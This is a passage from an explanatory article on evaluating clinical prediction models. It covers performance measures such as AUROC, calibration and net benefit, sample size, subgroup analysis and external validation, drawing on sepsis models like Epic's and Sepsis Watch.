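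The gait study shows that a label-shuffling test can give false reassurance. When Sifat and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses among all 133 participants, the average AUROC was 0.498, which suggests that the procedure was sound. When they shuffled only within each site, it was 0.867, close to the 0.908 that the same model reached with the true diagnoses. Shuffling within sites could change the labels only in Seattle, because everyone at each of the other two sites had the same diagnosis. Most of the model's apparent skill therefore came from those two sites, where the effects of disease and site can't be separated.

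## Choosing measures that reveal failure

A test without leakage can still hide a model's faults if developers summarise the results with the wrong measure. In an invented example, two models predict sepsis for the same 1,000 ward patients, of whom 100 develop it. Each model gives every patient one of only two possible scores, and both models are well calibrated.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
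| Risk given by a high score | 40% | 20% |
| Risk given by a low score | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Septic patients with a high score | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other patients with a high score | 90 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 63% |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

If staff act on every high score, model B finds 30 more cases than model A and causes 270 more false alarms, or nine for each extra case. Many hospitals would accept that ratio if the action were a nurse's examination, but not if it were a drug with serious side effects. Hospitals cannot use the AUROC to choose between the models, and model A has the higher accuracy and F1 whatever the action is.

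### What accuracy, F1 and AUROC leave out

Accuracy gives a missed case and a false alarm equal weight, so software that never raised an alert would score 90%, higher than both models here.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. One team's model was 97.25% accurate on held-back images but found only 66% of the abnormal ones. Calling every image normal would have been about 95% accurate. When the team lowered the threshold to find 90% of the abnormal images, only 8.9% of the images the model flagged were abnormal (its positive predictive value).

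F1 combines sensitivity and PPV:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula omits true negatives, the healthy patients whom the model correctly does not flag. If the hospital added 9,000 healthy patients and model A gave them all low scores, its false-positive rate would drop from 10% to 0.9%, but its F1 would still be 0.48. F1 also depends on which outcome developers call "positive". If they count "no sepsis" as the positive class, model A's F1 rises to 0.93 without any change in its predictions.

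The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including those that no clinic would use. Another team's model in the Barrett's competition had an AUROC of 0.78 during development. At the threshold that found 90% of the abnormal images, its PPV was about 1%. Only about 1% of the images were abnormal, so at that threshold the model did little better than flagging images at random.

### Calibration intercept, slope and plot

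Calibration needs its own measures because the AUROC does not measure it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use this estimate to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but its predicted risks were too low.

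The simplest check of calibration divides the observed number of cases by the number predicted. For ADNEX this ratio was 1.23, because the predicted risks added up to only about 353 cancers. The calibration intercept and slope, which revealed the harm done by class balancing, come from fitting two formulas to the test patients' outcomes, using log odds (the logarithm of the odds):

log odds of the outcome = a + log odds of the predicted risk

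log odds of the outcome = c + b × log odds of the predicted risk

The intercept, *a*, should ideally be 0. For ADNEX it was 0.81, so the odds of cancer were on average about 2.25 times as high as predicted. A predicted risk of 10% would then correspond to a true risk of about 20%.

The slope is *b* and should ideally be 1. If it is 0.5 and *c* is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of 25%. Such predictions are too extreme, often because the model has overfitted. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.05, so the spread of its predictions was about right, although the predictions were too low.

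Both numbers can be ideal while the model is wrong for some patients, for example if it overestimates risks near 5% and underestimates those near 20%. A calibration plot can reveal such errors by showing predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, either for groups of patients or as a smooth curve. The curve of a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, whereas the ADNEX curve was almost entirely above it. Cabitza and colleagues recommend checking calibration particularly around the thresholds that doctors use, because errors there change decisions.

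Van Calster and colleagues advise against relying on a statistical test for calibration. A badly calibrated model can easily pass in a small study, and a good model can fail in a very large one because of a trivial error.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the consequences of right and wrong decisions into the measure. It starts from a threshold *t*, the risk at which acting and not acting are equally good. If *B* is the benefit of acting on a patient with the disease and *H* is the harm of acting on one without it, then

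t × B = (1 − t) × H, so H / B = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 5% therefore means that one case found is worth 19 false alarms. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, give the formula that follows when a true positive counts as 1:

net benefit = TP/n − [t / (1 − t)] × FP/n

For model B at a threshold of 5%, this is 90/1,000 − (1/19) × 360/1,000 = 0.071. The table compares both models with acting on everyone and acting on no one.

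| Strategy | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Model B | 0.071 | 0.000 |
| Act on everyone | 0.053 | −0.125 |
| Act on no one | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At a threshold of 5%, which might suit a quick examination, model B's advantage over model A is equivalent to finding about 16 more septic patients per 1,000 without extra false alarms. Model A is hardly better there than examining everyone. At 20%, which might suit a riskier treatment, model A is clearly better and model B is useless. A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of thresholds doctors consider reasonable.

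Poor calibration can eliminate net benefit. If model B's scores were a fifth of what they should be, its high score would be 4%, so nobody would reach the 5% threshold. The net benefit would be zero, although the AUROC would still be 0.75.

### The 2025 guidance and its critics

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures against two criteria in their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025). The first is that the measure is "proper", meaning that on average no model can beat one that gives the true risks. The second is that it measures either statistical performance or the value of decisions, without confusing the two. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and F1 met neither.

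Improper measures such as accuracy and F1 can fall even when a model's predictions improve, as happened with ADNEX. Recalibrating the model on the test patients brought its predicted risks closer to the truth, but at the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76. The recalibrated model identified 13 more cancers but recommended extensive surgery for 105 more women with benign tumours. At that threshold, finding 13 more cancers justifies up to 117 such operations, so recalibration was slightly worthwhile, and net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444.

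The guidance recommends reporting four things:

- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of clinical utility
- a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the condition.

Researchers can add sensitivity together with specificity, or PPV together with its counterpart for unflagged patients, as description.

Cabitza and colleagues object to the AUROC because it treats all thresholds as relevant. They would select models by partial AUROC or average net benefit over a clinically meaningful range. Van Calster and colleagues reject partial AUROCs. A seemingly sensible requirement, such as at least 90% sensitivity, can imply very different thresholds depending on prevalence and specificity.

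Millard and colleagues show that net benefit values at different thresholds can be compared or averaged only under particular assumptions. A hospital may use a higher threshold because the treatment does more harm or because it does less good. In the second case, a true positive is worth less, but the formula still counts it as 1.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers often don't know the exact threshold when they choose a model. The Brier score doesn't require one, but it gives equal weight to all thresholds from 0% to 100%, including many that make no clinical sense. The paper proposes a version that covers only a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. This would help a developer whose model will serve several hospitals. A hospital that has already decided what an alert will trigger can use net benefit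 at its own threshold.

These critics agree with the guidance that accuracy is a poor default. But it is still widely used. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and AUROC was the most common at the third, which specialises in health.

### Scores that change during a stay

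When a model updates its score throughout a hospital stay, researchers must decide whether to count patients or predictions. Tuttle and colleagues reported two sets of results for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, using the same stays, definition of sepsis and alert threshold. The results differed because one set counted patients and the other counted predictions.

| | Per patient | Per prediction |
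|---|---|---|
| Score for stays with sepsis | Highest in the 8 hours before onset | Highest in the past 2 hours, checked every hour |
| Score for other stays | Highest in the whole stay | Highest in the past 2 hours, checked every hour |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| Question answered | Does the model flag patients shortly before sepsis begins? | Does a high score now mean sepsis within 8 hours? |

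The per-patient evaluation selects scores using the time of sepsis onset, which nobody knows in advance. It also discards false alarms that occur more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. The per-prediction result avoids these problems, although it depends on using an eight-hour window.

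Neither figure accounts for how a hospital handles alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms muted useful alerts in patients who later developed sepsis.

Evaluating a model once per patient, instead of on every hourly score, does not always raise its measured performance. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) took a neural network trained on American data and tested it on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.67 using every hourly score and about the same using only each patient's highest score. In this study, patients without sepsis tended to have longer records, which gave them more chances of a high score. Matching the length of the records raised the highest-score AUROC by 0.08. A third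 method, which used one score six hours before onset, gave 0.61. This method can show how early a warning is possible, but no ward could apply it, because staff don't know when sepsis will begin.

### Uncertainty and the size of the test set

Suppose a model detects 45 of 50 cases. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. A hospital that needs at least 85% cannot tell from this test whether the model is good enough.

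The number of cases needed for a margin of error *d* around an expected sensitivity *p* is roughly

cases = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of error of five percentage points requires 139 patients with the condition. If 2% of patients have the condition, the evaluation needs about 6,950 patients in total. For specificity, the same calculation applies to patients without the condition, who are usually plentiful.

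Early advice was to include at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. That may be too few for calibration. The standard error of the logarithm of the observed-to-predicted ratio is approximately

√[(1 − prevalence) / cases]

With 100 cases and a prevalence of 10%, a measured ratio of 1 between predicted and observed cases has a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.20, so the model could be predicting a fifth too many cases or a sixth too few. With 400 cases, the interval would be about half as wide. Researchers now have formulas for the sample size needed to assess calibration, the AUROC and net benefit, and should use the largest of the three results. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) shows that the sample size for the AUROC, which used to require repeated numerical approximation, can be calculated directly.

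A confidence interval from a test set describes one fixed model and ignores the fact that training on a different sample of patients would have produced a different model. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, divide the total variance of a result into a part due to the training sample and a part due to the test sample. In their case study, the training sample accounted for 12% of the variance in the Brier score but 78% of the variance in the calibration slope. For the slope, even an infinitely large test set would have narrowed the full interval, which includes both sources of variance, by only about 12%. A hospital that wants to know how a finished model performs can use the ordinary interval, but the full interval matters to anyone judging whether the training data were sufficient.

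### Performance in subgroups

The Epic model's overall per-patient results hide wide variation by age:

| Age | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |
| All | 1,049 | 0.86 | 62% | 88% |

The AUROC was highest among the youngest patients, but the model missed almost two-thirds of their sepsis cases because few reached the alert threshold. Among the oldest patients, it flagged about a third of those who did not have sepsis. The oldest patients accounted for a quarter of all stays but about 60% of the false alarms. The AUROC was the same for men and women.

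The minimum sample size applies to each group separately. With only 54 cases, the sensitivity for patients under 34 could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%, while the interval for patients over 69 is much narrower, at 63% to 71%. The range for the younger patients is still low enough to cause concern. If a minority makes up 2% of patients and 10% of them develop sepsis, a random sample needs about 69,500 patients to include 139 cases from that group. It is usually more practical to recruit extra patients from the group for the test and report their results separately.

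Researchers should choose in advance which patient groups to compare, since some will look unusually good or bad by chance if they test enough of them. A separate calibration plot for each group can show whether the same score corresponds to the same risk in all of them. If a study finds no significant difference in performance for a small group, readers should check the confidence interval before concluding that the model is fair.

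### Comparison with a simpler alternative

A result is hard to interpret without a baseline. The net benefit of ADNEX was 0.443 at the 10% threshold, but extensive surgery for every woman would have given 0.428, because almost half had cancer. The model therefore added about 0.014, equivalent to avoiding 13 unnecessary extensive operations per 100 women without missing any additional cancers. This is useful, but a reader who saw only the 0.443 would greatly overestimate the model's contribution.

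Existing care is often harder to improve on than acting on everyone. Suppose that nurses on the invented ward, without a model, already identify 70 of the 100 septic patients and also examine 180 patients without sepsis. At a threshold of 5%, their net benefit is 0.061. Model B improves on this, but replacing the nurses' judgement with model A would make care worse, even though model A is better than examining everyone. To make this comparison, researchers need to record what staff would do for the same patients before the staff see the model's score.

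A complex model should also be compared with a simple one trained on the same data. In the Berlin study, the neural network beat logistic regression in every evaluation on the American data. On the Berlin patients, the neural network still did better on hourly scores with a six-hour window, but logistic regression matched or beat it at some other time windows. Logistic regression also did better when the researchers used a single score six hours before onset without matching the length of the records, even though they had not tuned it. A study confined to American patients would therefore have exaggerated the value of the extra complexity.

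*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 review of 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, all on tabular data. Machine learning had no advantage in AUROC over logistic regression. The review could not determine whether it had other advantages, because 56 of the 71 studies did not report calibration and only one reported clinical utility. The finding does not extend to images or free text, where Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly superior. For tabular data such as ages, vital signs and blood tests, developers should have to show that a complex model improves decisions enough to justify the extra data it needs and the difficulty of explaining it.

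## Testing at other hospitals and in later years

A model can do well on a leak-free test with sensible measures and still fail at another hospital, because the test patients came from the same wards, laboratories and record system as the training patients. External validation can reveal such failures, but different kinds of external test reveal different ones.

### What each kind of external test can find

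| Test | What is new | Faults it can reveal | Faults that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Later patients at the same hospital | Changes in treatment, coding or patient mix | Shortcuts tied to the hospital's own equipment and habits |
| Geographical | Patients at another hospital | Shortcuts and recording habits peculiar to the first hospital | Habits that both hospitals share |
| Setting | Another kind of care, such as an emergency department instead of a ward | Dependence on one mix of mild and severe cases | Habits common to both settings |
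| Leave-one-hospital-out | Each hospital in a dataset, in turn | Variation between hospitals | Anything common to the whole dataset |

Temporal validation is the easiest to arrange, since a hospital only has to wait for new data. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, almost three times the 2.8% who died. The AUROC showed no decline over those years, so a test reporting only the AUROC would not have revealed the problem.

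Testing a model at another hospital changes the people who fill in the records, as well as the scanners and laboratory, which stay the same when the model is tested on later patients at the original hospital. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, examined by 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians defined it differently. A model that used hormonal therapy as an input would therefore receive different information about similar patients.

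The variables linked to sepsis can differ even between departments of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that, at a single hospital, 95.1% of the clinical variables examined had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Some of that gap may be due to different numbers of patients, because significance is harder to reach in a small group. But white-cell count and creatinine, which doctors routinely use to spot sepsis, failed to separate septic patients from others in some departments. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent link in all nine departments.

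Developers who have data from several hospitals can use leave-one-hospital-out testing, also known as internal–external cross-validation. With ten hospitals, they train a model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test site once. The ten results show how much performance varies between hospitals, which a single external test cannot show. However, each result comes from a slightly different model, and none of the ten hospitals can provide an external test of the final model because it is trained on all of them.

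None of these tests can expose an error that every site shares. The algorithm that used medical costs as a proxy for illness would have predicted costs well at any hospital where Black patients received less care than equally sick White patients. The pneumonia models that rated asthma as protective would have passed wherever doctors rushed patients with asthma to intensive care. A model that detects collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them could pass in any country. Correcting such errors requires a better label or different inputs.

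### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on data from three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, on a scale from 0 to 100, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 12% involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

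Much of the fall to 0.63 probably comes from differences in how sepsis was defined and timed, rather than from using the model at a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, an author of the study, says that "Epic isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US public health officials and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted.

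A later result from the same hospital supports this explanation. The model's AUROC there fell from 0.87 to 0.62 when Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The higher figure exceeds any that Epic had reported, so sepsis was not obviously harder to predict in the Michigan patients than in Epic's. The choice of which predictions to count could explain the whole gap.

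Epic disputed the 2021 study at the time. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) quotes the company's statement that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning needed before real use. Epic said that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

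The last point is fair, and a hospital with a well-staffed response team might consider those patients worth the effort. The argument about thresholds is weaker, because a higher threshold would not have changed the AUROC and would have reduced false alarms only by missing more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. Tuning would also have been limited, because Dutta and colleagues describe version 1 as a formula with fixed weights.

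### Nine hospitals and a meta-analysis

A single hospital might be unusual, so the next study compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. The figures for each hospital appear in a later meta-analysis by Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*:

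| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.80, but it depends mostly on hospitals A and B. Among the other seven, it shrinks to about −0.2. The table is good evidence that the model did badly at two hospitals with a great deal of sepsis, but it gives little support for a general rule that a hospital could use to predict its own result.

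Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and obtained a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with a confidence interval from 0.61 to 0.70. That interval describes the average hospital. A hospital deciding whether to switch the model on needs a prediction interval, the range in which the next hospital's result will probably fall. A simple version is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K)

where *K* is the number of results, *s* is their standard deviation and *t* is a multiplier that depends on *K* (2.23 for eleven results). Here *s* is 0.063, so the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.79. Before testing, a new hospital could expect anything from a coin toss to a fairly useful ranking. The true range may be wider, since the eleven results come from one network and one other hospital. Tuttle and colleagues cite published AUROCs for version 1 from 0.47 to 0.83, although these also reflect different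 decisions about which predictions to count.

The meta-analysis covers four other Epic tools with at least two outside studies each.

| Tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests | Range across outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
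| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

On average, the tools never performed better in outside tests than in the vendor's, but some of the outside tests were harder. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool included only patients with cancer, who are more alike than patients in general and harder to rank. The third, on 215,731 older adults, found an AUROC of 0.82. The deterioration tool almost exactly matched Epic's figure on average, but its AUROC ranged from 0.63 in a group of covid-19 patients to 0.85 at a hospital in the Yale network.

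Thresholds also transferred poorly between patient groups. At a score of 45, the end-of-life tool had a sensitivity of 63% among patients with metastatic cancer and 23% among the older adults.

### Version 2 of the Epic model

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used a single weighted formula at every hospital. Version 2, released in 2022, adds up the results of many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Its training label for sepsis is based on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still relied on version 1.

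Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed version 2 in live use at four US health systems. They recorded its scores for 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
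|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One specialist centre | One specialist centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

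A safety-net hospital treats patients regardless of their ability to pay.

These AUROCs are far above 0.65, but the patients were different. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less, which makes ranking easier. The fair comparison is with version 1, which ran silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 2 also kept most of its advantage when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians' first orders for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Its AUROCs then ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

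The study doesn't show which of Epic's changes improved the results. Version 2, unlike version 1, was trained on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used to test it. All four sites had also retrained version 2 on their own records before the test. The study was therefore a temporal test of four local models, and it doesn't establish how version 2 would perform at another hospital without local retraining.

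The variation between sites affects the choice of threshold. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of sepsis cases only when the threshold was as low as 14, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer. The model performed better at sites where more sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suspect that these cases are easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a stay. The two specialist centres had the lowest AUROCs, as expected from the nine-hospital study.

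Even the 60% sensitivity is a favourable estimate. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count was available, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before the first score that counted. In Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

When the researchers judged each score separately, staff would still have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

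In all four systems, a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised is labelled as not having it, because Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, requires a culture and antibiotics. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order both, which helps create the case it predicted. The sepsis rate did not change after the switch to version 2, which suggests that this effect was small, although the sites had already been using alerts from version 1.

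In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that most of the studies in the meta-analysis covered its first-generation models. The company cited the four-system study as independent validation of its current sepsis model and said it already advises customers to test and adapt models locally. Most of the studies did cover first-generation models, but the many organisations still using version 1 do not benefit from the improvements in version 2.

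### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke University in North Carolina trained Sepsis Watch, a neural network, on patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used it since 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021. Two of the departments belong to acute hospitals and two stand alone. The location, period and type of hospital all differed from those in the training data. The table uses figures from the preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*.

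| Emergency department | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City (hospital) | 3.8% | 0.919 | 24% |
| Barberton (hospital) | 3.7% | 0.906 | 23% |
| Wadsworth (standalone) | 1.9% | 0.928 | 20% |
| Green (standalone) | 1.0% | 0.960 | 16% |

The model still ranked patients very well, and its AUROC was about as high for Black patients as for White patients. However, the department with the best AUROC had the lowest PPV because few of its patients had sepsis. At Akron City, a threshold of 0.6 would have caught 84% of cases about four hours early, with 29 alerts a day, about 23 of them false. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would have caught almost every case but produced 147 alerts a day, with a PPV of 2%.

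The same figures suggest that the scores may be unreliable as estimates of risk. At Akron City, only 26% of alerts at a threshold of 0.9 were followed by sepsis within the study's 12-hour window. A nurse who took 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of sepsis in that time would greatly overestimate the risk. The study did not measure calibration.

Sepsis Watch may have performed well at the new hospitals partly because of its label. The criteria for sepsis included abnormal vital signs and laboratory values, and the model receives many of the same measurements. A fast heart rate, for example, means the same in Ohio as in North Carolina. The label also requires a blood culture order, so, like Sepsis-3, it misses septic patients whose infection nobody suspected. All four departments belong to one health system, so their results are closer to one successful external test than to four independent ones.

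### How often performance drops

Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 of them (14.7%) included or later received a test at a new hospital, although the share was rising. On average the AUROC fell by 0.037, which would take a model from 0.85 to about 0.81. The average conceals a wide spread:

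| Change in AUROC at the new hospital | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Fell by more than 0.05 | 49.5% |
| Changed by 0.05 or less | 45.0% |
| Rose by more than 0.05 | 5.5% |

The largest fall was 0.391 and the largest rise was 0.140. Models that predict death did no better than the rest. Hospitals agree on who has died, so these models should have lost less if differing definitions of the outcome caused most of the losses.

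These figures may not apply to hospitals in general. Two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU, were used in 83% of the externally tested studies and supplied all the data in 43% of them. Many "external" tests therefore just move a model from one well-known database to the other. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review covering one complication of intensive care, reports falls of nearly 0.05 to 0.1 and a similar reliance on public databases.

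A lower AUROC does not always mean that the model has become worse. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in outside data. The outside data came from clinical trials, which tend to recruit patients who are similar to one another. After the researchers adjusted for this, the median was 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the similarity among patients.

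When a model for predicting death from covid-19 was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, its pooled AUROC was 0.77, with a prediction interval from 0.63 to 0.87. The prediction interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was much wider, from 0.23 to 1.89. Another hospital using the model might therefore have seen anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted number of deaths to almost twice that number.

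### Five trials of schizophrenia drugs

The most discouraging results come from psychiatry. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks. The trials looked ideal for this because they covered the same diagnosis, used the same symptom scale and collected similar information about their 1,513 patients. The researchers derived 217 inputs from this information and measured balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.50.

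| How they tested the models | Average balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Adding trials to the training data did not help, and neither did a more flexible algorithm or other definitions of improvement. Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The trials may have recruited different kinds of patients under one diagnosis; one covered teenagers and another older adults. The data may have lacked important information, such as patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on features of a trial that are the same for everyone in it, whose effects no model can learn from that trial alone.

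The drop from 0.60 to 0.54 may be less dramatic than it looks, because the models had little skill to lose. The cross-validated score of 0.60 is probably too high, since the researchers chose the best of 400 combinations of settings using the same folds that produced the score. Part of the drop may therefore come from removing that bias. Either way, a reader who saw only the result from a single trial would have expected too much.

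The study does not show that clinical models generally fail in new settings. Remission after four weeks of treatment is hard to predict from baseline data, whereas sepsis that will develop within hours already affects vital signs. Sepsis Watch and the schizophrenia models are at opposite ends of the range in how well models transfer, and internal results alone do not show where a new model will fall.

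### One test for all, or a test at every hospital

Many researchers, journals and buyers treat a successful external test as a seal of approval. Collins and colleagues warn that the word "validated" encourages this, because it suggests that a model has met some agreed standard of usefulness. Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should ever call a model externally valid, because one test covers only one place and time, and even good results from dozens of hospitals would not guarantee good results at the next. They also question journals that demand an external test in every paper on a new model, since authors can respond by publishing results from whichever single site made the model look good.

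In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before use and repeat the test at intervals. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the patients a model will serve. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order. They write that if a readmissions model performed equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. Whether a prediction helps anyone also depends on what local staff do with it.

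Results from a children's hospital system provide some support for that last argument. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that a commercial model performed worse in two emergency departments than its vendor had claimed. But after the alerts began, septic children received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. Other changes over the same years could explain the improvement, but a buyer who rejected the model because of its accuracy alone might have made a mistake.

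The case for independent external tests is still stronger than these critics allow. Hundreds of hospitals had installed version 1 of the Epic model before outsiders published a thorough check, and one study in Michigan gave all of them reason to doubt it. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) drew this lesson in the subtitle of *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, "The Importance of External Validation". A hospital choosing between products also needs evidence before it installs any of them. Rockenschaub and colleagues argue that a model intended for many hospitals should be judged by its accuracy across a range of them.

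Replacing external tests with local ones would hurt small hospitals most. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 370 patients with sepsis. If 2% of its encounters involve sepsis, it needs more than 18,000 encounters, which a small hospital may take years to collect. It would also need staff who can run the analysis, and its labels could have the same hidden faults as other hospitals' labels.

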